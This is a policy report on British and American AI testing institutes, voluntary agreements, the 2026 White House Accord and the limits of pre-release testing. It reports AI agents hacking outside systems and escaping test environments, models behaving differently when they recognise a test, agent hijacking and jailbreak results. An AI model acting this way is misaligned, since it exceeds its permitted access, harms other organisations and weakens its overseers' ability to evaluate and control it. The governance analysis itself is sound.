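By then ministers had been under pressure for months. Over the summer OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI itself had reported cases in which AI agents took consequential actions their operators had not intended. In one, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In a letter published by UK Parliament, the government was asked whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient after that incident. In a September letter to Byrne, who chairs the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, Narayan (2026) committed only to keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration".

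The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) describes measures the government announced on 12 October. The government would use frontier models to look for weaknesses in its computer systems, following two pilots that helped find and fix more than a thousand. It would also consider using the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, already before Parliament, to protect hospitals, utilities and other essential services against AI risks, including loss of control. Officials would work out how organisations should identify and report serious incidents and near misses. AISI and the NCSC would plan how to respond to incidents involving AI agents, which could spread faster and wider than the emergencies governments usually prepare for.

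These plans gave AISI more work but no power to require companies to provide a model. Narayan urged companies that could not adequately control the risks not to "release the system", but this was only a request. He also announced that AISI was again evaluating the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, according to Muncaster's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* (2026).

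Carla Baker of the security company Palo Alto Networks told Muncaster that the effectiveness of a reporting duty would depend on which organisations it covered and what counted as an incident. Companies would also have to monitor their agents closely enough to notice incidents. She pointed out that it had taken months for anyone to detect and disclose an OpenAI agent's intrusion into Australia's Medicare portal, so a reporting duty would have done little good during that time.

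### The committee's ten gaps

Byrne's committee took evidence the day after the announcement. It heard first from former OpenAI and Anthropic employees who had left over safety concerns, then from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind, and finally from AISI and senior officials, according to *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026).

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) followed on 18 November. Labour had promised binding regulation of the companies developing the most powerful models in its 2024 manifesto, but the committee found that Britain still had no legislative framework for frontier AI. It praised AISI as an internationally recognised centre of expertise and wanted the government to protect and strengthen AISI's voluntary cooperation with companies and its access to talent. It also said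 voluntary cooperation could not guarantee access to models before release, disclosure of incidents, or action when AISI and a company disagreed about a model's safety.

The committee identified ten gaps in British arrangements and made recommendations on each. Several concern AISI directly:

- The law gives no public body a right of access to models.
- Nobody independent has to verify companies' claims about safety.
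- Companies do not have to report incidents.
- The government has no power to restrict or halt a deployment.

The list also covers companies' internal use of models before release, the irreversible release of open weights, and protection for whistleblowers. Including internal use is sensible given the directors' letter. If companies use their strongest models to build the next generation before selling them, testing just before release is too late to address some of the risk.

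The committee argued that a government accountable to Parliament and informed by research, not AISI, should decide what level of risk is acceptable. It also thought no single law would be enough, and suggested combining targeted rules, digital rights, criminal penalties for misuse, international cooperation and a legal duty on developers to prevent harm.

### A role beyond testing before release

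In September the White House asked American companies to withhold new models from AISI until US agencies had reviewed them. Access returned after 17 days. In an essay published the day before the committee's report, Cavanaugh and Camilleri concluded that AISI could no longer take that access for granted and should develop work that depends less on it.

They propose that AISI support Britain's AI assurance industry, the firms that test and check AI systems for paying customers, but acknowledge that this would need a political decision to widen AISI's mandate. Inspect could become the industry's standard software. AISI could help define what the government should require of firms that test AI for critical infrastructure, and Britain's national accreditation service could certify those that qualify.

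They also want AISI to lead research on AI verification (ways to check developers' claims about their systems) or on methods for identifying AI agents and tracing their actions. They think AISI could be an honest broker here because it belongs to neither AI superpower. They say it should not become a research funder or lead the adoption of AI in public services, to avoid overstretching its technical staff.

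The plan is a good hedge against losing access, and Inspect shows that AISI can be influential without privileged access to models. But helping British firms win business is hard to reconcile with being an honest broker, since foreign governments might suspect AISI of writing standards to suit British industry. AISI would also still need the companies' help with closed models already on sale, because an ordinary customer cannot switch off a model's cyber safeguards the way AISI did for Zero Energy. Giving less attention to testing before release would therefore only reduce AISI's dependence on the companies' goodwill.

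### Statutory powers or goodwill

Defenders of the voluntary arrangement can point out that companies have lent AISI unreleased models, removed safeguards for its tests and fixed problems that it found. A statute can require a company to hand over a model, but it cannot easily make the company's engineers helpful, and lawyers might limit them to what the text demanded. Companies may also speak more freely to a body that cannot punish them, as Araujo and colleagues argued in 2024.

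The interruption in September weakens this case in one respect. According to Cavanaugh and Camilleri, it followed a request from the White House, so AISI could have lost access even if the companies trusted it completely. A British law might not have prevented the interruption either, because companies facing conflicting demands from two governments could have obeyed the American one and released their models later in Britain. But a legal duty would have given them a reason to resist the request.

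The case for legally requiring companies to cooperate is stronger for incidents and internal use of models than for testing before release. A company gains from having skilled outsiders test its model for free, so voluntary testing can last. It gains much less from telling a government that its AI agents have attacked somebody's network, or that its staff read only a tiny fraction of the alerts from its monitoring systems. Voluntary disclosure is least reliable in these areas, and a fairly narrow law would add the most here by requiring companies to report serious incidents and answer questions about the models they use internally.

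A minister or a separate regulator could enforce such a law, with the power to demand information and impose fines, and call on AISI for technical advice. This would keep AISI a research body, although companies would still be more guarded if they knew that what they told its scientists might reach the regulator. That loss of openness seems worth accepting for serious incidents, but less so for the everyday exchanges between testers and engineers that improve evaluations.

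British law would also have limited reach. The committee noted that American and Chinese firms develop most of the leading models, outside Britain's jurisdiction. Parliament could set conditions for selling in Britain, and it has more power over Google DeepMind, which has its headquarters in London. It would have little power over a Chinese developer that publishes its models' weights and sells nothing in the country.

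## The American center, from safety institute to CAISSI

The American government's testing body has had three names in three years and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It is much smaller than AISI and has no binding power of its own, although most of the companies whose models AISI wants to test are American and subject to American law, and the department that houses CAISSI can restrict what they export. During 2026 the Trump administration became far more willing to interfere with the release of new models, but it gave the main role in judging them to other agencies.

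### Three names

The Commerce Department announced the US AI Safety Institute in the week of the Bletchley summit and placed it inside NIST, the standards agency, whose technical guidance is mostly voluntary for companies. The institute was to help carry out an executive order on AI that President Biden had signed a few days earlier. According to the department's *At the Direction of President Biden* (2023), it would help develop standards for testing models and authenticating AI-generated content, and give researchers places to study emerging risks. It would draw on academia, industry and civil society, and "align and coordinate" its work with institutes in allied countries.

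Elizabeth Kelly became the institute's first director, according to *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Key Executive Leadership*. A year after Biden's order, the U.S. Department of Commerce listed a safety consortium of about 280 members, new guidance and new software among its achievements.

In June 2025 Howard Lutnick, President Trump's commerce secretary, turned the institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He complained that "censorship and regulations" had for too long operated under the guise of national security. As a description of the institute this is odd, since it had no power to regulate anyone. U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* gives the new center six duties:

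1. Write security guidelines and help industry to develop voluntary standards.
2. Make voluntary agreements with developers, and lead unclassified tests for national security risks.
3. Evaluate American and "adversary" systems, the adoption of foreign ones, and the state of international competition.
4. Look for security flaws, backdoors (hidden ways to control a system) and foreign influence in adversaries' systems.
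5. Coordinate testing with other agencies, including those for defence, energy and intelligence.
6. Represent American interests abroad, by resisting "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology and ensuring American dominance of international AI standards.

The center received its third name after Trump ordered the executive branch to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", according to Open Magazine's *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy*. The center therefore still deals with ordinary AI systems, despite its name. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* repeats the six duties almost word for word, with "SI" in place of "AI", but omits NIST's Information Technology Laboratory, which the 2025 statement named as a partner in work on standards.

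| Duty | Safety institute, 2023 | CAISI, 2025 | CAISSI, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guidelines and standards | For safety, security and testing | For security | Unchanged |
| Testing advanced models | For safety and trust | For "demonstrable" national security risks | Unchanged |
| Authenticating AI-generated content | Listed | Absent | Absent |
| Working with civil society | Listed | Absent | Absent |
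| Foreign relations | Align work with allied institutes | Resist foreign regulation and lead on standards | Unchanged |
| Assessing adversaries' models and competition | Absent | Added | Unchanged |

The real change came in 2025, and people disagreed about how much it mattered. Carvao (2025) called it a pivot from long-term risk mitigation and public accountability towards innovation, speed and competitiveness. Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, was more pleased. He took the center's focus on vulnerabilities and model evaluation as a sign that the administration saw innovation and security as compatible, and he asked lawmakers to give the center enough resources and authority.

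Both views are reasonable. Someone testing whether a model could help make a biological weapon would have had much the same job before and after the change. The duties that disappeared had less to do with national security, and the new ones mostly concern competition with China. But a duty's absence from the list does not mean the work stopped. According to NIST, for example, the center has done joint work with AISI since 2025.

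### The DeepSeek evaluation

The new priorities are clearest in the center's evaluation of DeepSeek, a Chinese developer whose open-weight models had quickly become popular. Trump's AI Action Plan had directed the center to study frontier models from China and publish the results. NIST released *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* on 30 September 2025.

The center compared three DeepSeek models (R1, its update R1-0528, and V3.1) with four American ones (Anthropic's Opus 4 and OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and gpt-oss, which is also open-weight). It used 19 benchmarks, or standard sets of tasks. Some were public, and the center had built others privately with universities and federal agencies. NIST later tested another Chinese model, Kimi K2 Thinking, and referred readers to the DeepSeek report for the method. The Kimi tasks included attacking vulnerable software,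 fixing bugs, answering advanced science questions and solving competition mathematics problems.

The best American model beat V3.1, the strongest of the three from DeepSeek, on almost every benchmark. The gap was largest in software engineering and hacking, where the best American model solved over 20 per cent more tasks. The center also found that one American model, GPT-5 mini according to Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025), cost 35 per cent less on average for similar performance across 13 benchmarks. This was probably the most surprising result, because DeepSeek had a reputation for being cheap.

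The differences in security were much larger. The evaluators tested agent hijacking, in which malicious instructions are used to divert an agent from its user's task. Agents running on R1-0528, the most secure DeepSeek model, were on average 12 times more likely to follow these instructions than those running on the American frontier models. In a simulated environment, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole login details. When the evaluators used a common jailbreaking technique, a way of wording requests to get past a model's safeguards, R1-0528 responded to 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models.

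In the last comparison, which was political, DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American ones. The underlying rates are less dramatic. According to *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025), V3.1 did this in 5 per cent of its English answers and 12 per cent of its Chinese ones, compared with 2 to 3 per cent for the American models.

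The hijacking result is the most useful one for a company deciding whether to let an agent read its email. The gap in jailbreaking results matters less than it seems, because users can get around an open-weight model's safeguards anyway, as NIST acknowledged in a later report on another Chinese model. Outsiders cannot easily check results from private benchmarks, though keeping the questions private stops developers from training on them.

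### Safety testing or trade policy

Critics could object that testing a rival country's products serves trade policy as well as safety. Lutnick encouraged this suspicion when he presented the DeepSeek results, saying they showed that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". NIST (2026) gave further grounds for it in a March 2026 presentation, which listed five focus areas for the center, including shaping the international environment to support the adoption of American AI and tracking strategic competition with China. A ministry in a third country choosing between an American and a Chinese model therefore has reason to be wary of the center's advice, even if every number in its reports is right.

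The center's later reports, however, make it hard to dismiss the testing as propaganda. In 2026 the center found that DeepSeek V4 was cheaper to use than GPT-5.4 mini, the most cost-competitive American model in the comparison, on five of seven benchmarks. DeepSeek V4 cost between 53 per cent less and 41 per cent more, depending on the benchmark. NIST published this result although it undercut the most striking claim of the year before.

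The V4 report also shows why independent tests are useful. DeepSeek's own data put V4 level with American models that were about two months old. The center's tests, which included non-public benchmarks, put it level with GPT-5, which was about eight months old.

In the summer the center assessed GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. NIST called it probably the most capable open-weight model in the world when it was released in June. Its safeguards blocked fewer sensitive biological questions than those of the American models, but it seemed to resist hijacking and jailbreaking better than other Chinese open-weight models the center had tested. The center judged its hacking ability similar to that of Anthropic's Opus 4.6, which had come out in February. That lag of about four months is at the short end of the four to seven months that Britain's AISI estimated for such models. The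 agreement is some reassurance about the American measurements, because Britain does not have the same commercial stake in AI.

Any bias probably lies more in the choice of models and in what politicians say about the results than in the scores. These reports use American models mainly as a standard of comparison, which may have an innocent explanation. Anyone can download and test a Chinese open-weight model, but the center tests unreleased American models under voluntary agreements, and an unflattering report could put that access at risk. The most recent agreements are with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to CDO Magazine's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

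### Budget and leadership in 2026

ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story of 8 November, puts the center's funding at $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's budget. For the 2026 fiscal year, Congress provided $1.85 billion for NIST and directed at least $55 million to AI research and measurement, but capped funding for expanding this work through the center at $10 million, according to Federal Budget IQ. The center's share is about half of one per cent of NIST's funding.

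With so little money, the center depends on partners. Its first benchmark with Scale AI, a company that builds tests for governments and businesses, came out in October 2026, some 20 months after they announced the partnership. The government chose the subject of the benchmark, DualChem, which FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes as 600 chemistry questions whose answers could be used for good or harm.

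Scale tested roughly 30 frontier models on DualChem. They averaged about 50 per cent accuracy, and the best reached about 67 per cent. The models usually answered even when they identified a question as potentially dangerous. Contrary to the researchers' expectations, they did not refuse more often when the risk was high and the benefit low. Scale says it could build similar tests for any other subject the government cares about, but a center that relies on contractors for its tests still needs enough experts of its own to judge them.

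The center has also had trouble keeping a director. In April 2026 the administration hired one and dismissed him within days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months. *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) reported that a department official described Fall's appointment as interim from the start. NIST's director, Arvind Raman, took over as acting head. Officials expected to name a permanent one within weeks but had not done so as of early November.

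In August members of Congress began asking why the center had suddenly stopped publishing reports on how safely particular AI systems performed. The Associated Press wrote that the center had stopped publishing its research, but this seems too broad. NIST lists two documents that the center has issued since its latest change of name. One gives practices for handling incidents that occur while companies train and test models, and the other is a draft on evaluating uplift, open for comment until 22 February 2027. The center seems to have stopped publishing only its findings about named models, which the public would find harder to get elsewhere than the rest of its work.

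### Reporting to the White House

The Associated Press also reported that the administration had recently asked the center's officials to report informally to a White House office. Its sources were two former government officials who spoke anonymously to protect current staff from repercussions. The White House did not answer specific questions about the center.

Critics fear that political appointees could alter or mute the center's findings to please the AI industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, told the Associated Press that she hoped for nonpartisan or bipartisan experts who could make policy in the public interest. The same story compares the center with the federal agency that crash-tests cars. That agency publishes its data and sets national safety standards, but the center sets no binding standards and has stopped publishing its results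 on particular models.

Other people think that being closer to the president could bring the center more prominence and perhaps more money. This is plausible, because a small division of a standards agency can easily lose arguments with larger departments, and Trump has been building a new structure for AI policy at the White House. In October he announced a "Super Intelligence Force" (CBS News, *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*). If the people running that group listen to the center's scientists, the scientists' tests may influence decisions that they would otherwise hear about afterwards.

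The center could gain influence while losing independence, though by early November its budget and leadership showed little sign of greater influence. It was never very independent, because the commerce secretary could change its mandate by press release. AISI is not fully independent either, because its staff answer to ministers. The combination of reporting to the White House and not publishing results is more worrying than either alone, because outsiders cannot see whether the center has softened a finding. The informality of the arrangement makes this worse, since outsiders also cannot tell who may ask for changes.

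### The June executive order

Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on 2 June 2026, deals mainly with the danger that AI will help people attack computer systems. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) called it the administration's first direct engagement with pre-deployment testing of frontier models, but that description leaves out the center's own agreements with companies.

The order, published in the Federal Register, sets up a two-part process. First, agencies develop classified benchmarks of hacking ability and decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic spying and the security of government systems, makes the designation after consulting other officials. Second, the agencies agree on a voluntary framework with developers. Under it, a company can ask whether a model it is building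 would qualify, and can give the government access to a covered model up to 30 days before release. Selected trusted partners can also get access, to help protect critical infrastructure.

The center does not lead this work. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* assigns it to the Treasury, the Department of War (through the NSA) and the Department of Homeland Security, and lists NIST's director only among the officials they must consult. The center's mandate still describes it as industry's "primary point of contact" in government for testing, but limits it to leading unclassified evaluations. A company with a model that might be dangerous in hackers' hands now has to deal with the NSA as well as the center.

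Involving the NSA makes sense because it knows more about real attacks than a standards agency does. But other countries and most outside scientists cannot check or reuse a classified test. NIST's published guidance is the part of the American system that other institutes can most easily build on, and the order puts the most consequential tests elsewhere.

### Licensing in practice

Some officials had compared the intended system to an "FDA for AI", after the agency that approves medicines. Tech Policy Press pointed out that the order rules this out by stating that nothing in it authorises mandatory licensing or preclearance. According to Just Security, the administration could not in any case have lawfully imposed such a system without an existing law, which the order does not invoke, or a new one from Congress.

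Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (Lawfare, 2026) nevertheless calls the result a "de facto AI model licensing system". Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* also argues that the framework is voluntary "in name only". This view rests largely on how the government behaved. Within two weeks of the order, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. The Brennan Center (2026) suggested that this chaotic episode might preview how regulation would work. Later in June, the administration pressed OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 model to a small group of government-approved partners.

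After that, a company deciding whether to offer early access knew that the government might block its product if it refused. It could still refuse lawfully, and might win in court. But the government could restrict its exports in the meantime, and a company can lose its lead over competitors in a few weeks. A request made under these conditions has much of the force of a licence requirement.

In other respects the system falls short of licensing, which normally has published criteria, deadlines and a way to appeal. The administration reportedly finished the framework in early August but did not publish it. Conner's open questions in October included which models the framework covers, who has seen it, and whether it stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments. According to PYMNTS, Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on technology, told Politico that the government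 had done no preparatory work, had hired none of the experts it needed, and now had an "opaque, almost vibes-based system" for deciding what to approve.

"De facto licensing" is a fair description of what Anthropic and OpenAI faced in June, although these are only two cases and the text of the framework might change that assessment. The American government has therefore exercised the strongest power a public body can have over a company, stopping a release, while its AI safety institute still has only the weakest powers. Companies have reason to dislike this arrangement too, because an official who must justify a decision with published tests is easier to argue with than one who doesn't have to explain it.

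### What Congress might do

So far the executive branch has created and reshaped the center on its own, and Congress's clearest actions have been the $10 million and its questions in August. A broader bipartisan discussion draft from June would create a federal framework for governing AI and temporarily override certain state laws, according to the law firm Pillsbury.

Oversight may become stricter after the Democrats' victory in the November midterm elections. Zoe Lofgren, the Democrat who expects to lead the House science committee, said the committee had "a lot to cover" after the administration's cuts to research, according to FedScoop's *House Democrats plot to make Trump’s science cuts ‘more difficult’* (2026). The committee oversees nearly all federal research, so it could press the center to explain its silence and its new reporting line. A request alone could not make the administration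 publish the results. A law giving the center a protected budget or a duty to publish would need the president's signature or enough votes to override a veto.

The most developed plan for enlarging the center's work comes from outside Congress. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda* proposes that the Commerce Department sponsor a new laboratory, which an outside organisation would run for the government. The proposal treats the center as a base of expertise but finds that no existing federal institution has the flexibility, scale and technical depth for the job. The laboratory would advance the science of AI and reduce security risks, and it would solve the shortage of money and staff. But it would also promote American AI products abroad and help enforce export controls, so it would not remove the suspicion that American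 safety testing is partly trade policy.

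## Company power and the limits of state-led testing

AISI and CAISI test unreleased models under voluntary agreements, so the companies have a large say in what the testers see and when. Some critics conclude that companies shape the bodies that check them. Others object that governments focus on national security and neglect the people AI already harms at work, in housing or in their dealings with the police.

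### From Bletchley to joint research

Companies made promises of this kind before the institutes existed. In July 2023 leading developers gave the White House a list of voluntary commitments. According to *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), an entry in the AGORA database of AI policy documents, the Biden administration said at the same time that it would pursue bipartisan legislation. Congress has still not passed a general law on frontier models, and further voluntary agreements have followed.

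| Agreement | What the company gives | What it may refuse | Who sees the results | After a bad result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley testing pledges, November 2023 | Models for governments to test before and after release | Any particular model, or deeper access to it | The company and the testing government, which may tell other governments | The company decides what to do |
| American agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, August 2024 | Major new models before and after release, and joint research | Everything, since the agreements are voluntary | The company and the American institute, working with AISI | The institute suggests improvements |
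| AISI's research agreement with Google DeepMind, December 2025 | Models, data and ideas for joint projects | Any project it does not want | Both partners, and the public if they publish | Nothing formal, because the subject is research |
| White House Accord, September 2026 | Promises about its own controls and auditors | Any test by a government | A committee of the company's board | The company fixes the problem |

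The Bletchley statement described a shared ambition to test models, and sceptics pointed out that its wording avoided binding any company. Within six months Politico reported, citing four people close to the matter, that OpenAI and Meta were about to release new models without letting the British institute test them first. Nick Clegg, a former British deputy prime minister who was then Meta's president of global affairs, told Politico that companies could not jump through hoops "in each and every single different jurisdiction" and that Meta's main relationship was with the American institute.

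That report's accuracy is still unclear. People at AISI and at one of the companies apparently disputed it in private, saying that Google DeepMind was not the only developer sharing unreleased models. They could not say more because information about such models is secret. This secrecy also weakens the pledges, since the public can hardly shame a company into keeping a promise if nobody may say whether it has kept it.

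The American agreements were more definite. NIST announced that OpenAI and Anthropic would each give the American institute access to major new models, and that the institute would suggest safety improvements in return. Before the end of 2024, the British and American institutes had jointly tested a model from each company. The American testers got past the built-in safeguards of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet in most cases, and published this result about four weeks after Anthropic began selling the model. When NIST announced the agreements, it mentioned no duty to act on such a finding.

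The AI Security Institute (AISI) calls its newer agreement with Google DeepMind a "research MOU", or memorandum of understanding, which usually has no legal force. The company offered to share models, data and ideas for work on subjects such as monitoring a model's written reasoning. Joint research gives AISI's staff more time than a hurried test before release does, and regular contact with the people who build the models. But both sides have to agree on the projects, and a company is unlikely to propose one that might embarrass it.

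### The White House Accord

The most recent agreement moves away from government testing altogether. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI, which is part of SpaceX, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign. Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) quotes much of the text, under which each company sets up four layers of control:

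1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment. They cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and aim to stop models from hacking or entering computer systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment of the controls.
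4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them and makes sure that the company fixes what they find.

Recent disclosures by AI companies clearly prompted the accord's clause about hacking. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, notes that three signatories had disclosed incidents in which their models got out of test environments. In four cases, Anthropic's Claude models had entered other organisations' systems without permission. Trump called the accord morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves.

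Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, describes the "constitution" as the formal adoption of self-regulation. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told reporters it was only "a start". David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, seemed to consider the job done.

The accord originally had no deadlines. On 3 December the companies met the administration's AI task force, which the director of national intelligence chairs, and agreed to form the internal team and hire the auditor by 31 December. They also agreed to have minimum standards for their controls in place by 31 January 2027, according to a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. They would "aim" to hold the board committee's first review of compliance by the end of January. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire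 auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that no deadline requires the auditors to finish anything.

Oddly, a company has to hire its auditor a month before it needs any standards to audit against. Each company also writes its own standards, so six companies could have six different sets, and the public could then learn little from a clean audit at one about how it compares with another. None of the four layers involves CAISSI or any other government tester, and the published text does not require an auditor's report to be shown to anyone outside the company. ABC News reported in November that the administration had not said how it would monitor compliance.

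The accord may still have some effect. Boards tend to take an auditor's written warnings seriously, and a company preparing to go public, as Anthropic was, risks lawsuits if it misdescribes its controls. The signatories also accepted that turning the four layers into law might make sense. If Congress did so, it could add what the accord lacks, such as common standards and a duty to report to the government.

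### What a tester cannot learn without full access

Both government testers and hired auditors depend on how much the company lets them see. Most independent auditors start with roughly the access of a paying customer. According to *Toward Consistent Auditing of AI*, they typically use the public version of a system and rarely see its training data, code or training documents.

Testers with only a customer's access can find out whether known tricks get past a model's safeguards, but they cannot reliably measure what the model could do without those safeguards. When a model refuses to explain how to attack a network, the tester cannot tell whether it is withholding the knowledge or has none. An outsider who ran AISI's Zero Energy test on the public product would probably have received many refusals, which would have produced a reassuring score.

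Even with a version without safeguards, testers still judge the model by its behaviour, which may change when the model recognises a test. Apollo Research (2026), an organisation that evaluates models for deception, therefore wants outside evaluators to have white-box access, which would let them inspect the model's internal workings as well as its outputs. Apollo would benefit professionally from such access, but its argument is sound. Methods for interpreting those internal workings are still immature, so white-box access would only partly solve the problem.

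Training records would show how a model came to get its score. *AI's Measurement Trap* (Gasser, 2026) applies Goodhart's law, the observation that people judged by a measure start to work towards the measure and lose sight of its purpose. A developer might train a model on tasks that closely resemble a well-known safety test. The model would then do well on the test, perhaps without being any safer elsewhere. Testers can look for this if they know what the company trained the model on and which behaviour it rewarded, but they have to guess if they see only the finished model.

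The largest gap is what happens inside the company before release. Staff may use a new model for months to write code and run experiments, and it can cause harm during that time. Claude's four break-ins began in evaluation environments rather than in customer use. Basu also cites a New York Times report that OpenAI executives dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Testing even a perfect copy of the model would not have revealed those warnings. Finding them requires access to logs, incident reports and employees who feel free to talk.

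Companies have some good reasons to limit access. A model without safeguards is dangerous if stolen, and training methods are among a developer's most valuable secrets. These concerns justify secure rooms and vetted staff, which governments already know how to provide. They apply less to incident reports than to the models themselves.

### Documented and suspected influence

Control over access is the companies' clearest source of influence. The campaign group Torchbearer Community points out in *Evaluating AI Capabilities* that evaluators rely on companies for access, the timing of tests and the terms of confidentiality agreements. Clegg's comments to Politico show a company deciding for itself which government it would mainly deal with. The institutes probably sometimes take care to stay on good terms with companies that can make this choice.

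Staff move in both directions between the institutes and AI companies. AISI has recruited from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the American institute, joined Anthropic in 2025. That year Rishi Sunak, who founded the British institute as prime minister, took advisory posts at Microsoft and Anthropic. He has since argued that "companies can't be left to mark their own homework", in The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). These moves show that the people involved belong to a small professional world with shared assumptions, but they are not evidence that anyone has softened a finding.

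The argument about computing power is weaker, at least in Britain, where AISI can use public supercomputers. But a closed model usually stays on the developer's servers, so the company supplies much of the computing for a test and could in principle see the questions. *Code Dependency* (Shearer and Davies, 2026) argues more broadly that Labour's AI policy risks reinforcing technology monopolies, and calls for wider access to AI, more independent research and different forms of ownership. A government that relies on a few companies for economic growth may hesitate to confront them over safety, even if its testers find problems.

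OpenAI has publicly lobbied American policymakers to give CAISI more money and support, ABC News reported. It may sincerely want competent testers, or it may want a voluntary system to look good enough that legislators leave it alone, or quite possibly both. Firms that build and sell AI also play an important part in designing and promoting evaluations, Abdu and Jacobs (2026) note. The same evaluation can serve as marketing, as a tool of governance and as evidence for or against regulation.

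There is less evidence for critics' suspicions that institutes hold back criticism to protect their access to companies' models, or that industry pressure has narrowed their mandates. There seems to be no public case of a company persuading an institute to change a result. This is only slightly reassuring, because much of the work is confidential and such a case might never become public.

The most visible interference in 2026 came from governments. The White House interrupted AISI's access to new models, and the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw two products. Both events are hard to explain if companies control the state. Companies seem to have the most power over testers when no law applies and no senior politician is paying attention, as is usually the case in testing.

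### Flaws that cooperation has fixed

The defenders' best evidence comes from OpenAI's and Anthropic's September 2025 accounts of their work with the British and American institutes. The American testers had found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, which operates a computer for its user. They could combine these flaws with a hijacking attack to take over the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on websites. The attack worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

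AISI sent OpenAI more than a dozen reports on ways around its safeguards against biological misuse. OpenAI had supplied versions of its models that did not refuse requests, and unreleased prototypes of the safeguards, for this work. Anthropic said that one of the institutes' attacks led it to restructure its safeguards.

Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister, similarly said in a written answer in March 2026 that close collaboration with industry and allies had improved the security of AI models (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Speed is another advantage. According to The Star, AISI published its findings on Anthropic's Mythos model six days after the company announced the model, and security experts cited them widely.

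A test can be useful even if the company does not act on the result. A minister told the House of Lords that the institute shares its evidence on the most serious risks with the Home Office, the National Cyber Security Centre and other security bodies (Parallel Parliament, *Superintelligent AI*, 2026). Those bodies can warn hospitals or power companies to prepare. A bad result may therefore have consequences even under a purely voluntary agreement, though for the people defending against the model rather than for its maker.

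These successes are real, and they count against critics' claim that voluntary testing is just for show. But the companies also wanted to fix these flaws and could do so with little sacrifice. A finding that led a company to miss a launch date would be stronger evidence that institutes can influence companies, and none of the examples above involved one.

### Discrimination, work and rights

Even a tester with complete access to every frontier model would miss many of the harms that concern civil society groups. In September 2026, the Joint Committee on Human Rights published a report drawing on more than 70 written submissions and ten evidence sessions. Its examples of such harms include sexualised deepfakes of women and girls, software that flags workers for disciplinary action without reasonable cause, and facial recognition cameras used in public without people's consent. The people affected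 often do not know that AI was involved.

A laboratory test of a general-purpose model can't show how an employer or a police force will use it. Ho, Martin and Tagal (2026) argue that common evaluation methods, such as fixed benchmarks and short trials, reveal little about real-world performance or about which groups gain and lose. To find out whether a recruitment system rejects too many Black applicants, someone has to examine the system in use, with the employer's data, for long enough.

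The Joint Committee on Human Rights also objects that British law mostly applies when someone puts an AI system to use. It found that powerful developers have far too much freedom to pass liability on to their customers. A local council that buys a system may lack the skill to find its faults and the bargaining power to make the developer fix them. The committee's *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026) explains that no regulator can test such a system before release or block it.

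It wants an AI bill with heavier duties for riskier systems, and a single independent regulator. High-risk systems would need approval before anyone could supply or use them, and everyone in the supply chain would have to check for threats to human rights. Rijo (2026), in *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers*, describes a further proposal to ban some uses outright, including the use of software to infer people's emotions. An academic submission, *Written evidence (RAI0087) submitted to the Joint Committee on Human Rights*, recommends compulsory bias checks for high-risk systems and a reversed burden of proof. The organisation defending a decision would have to show that it was lawful, so a person who suspected discrimination would not have to prove how a secret system reached it.

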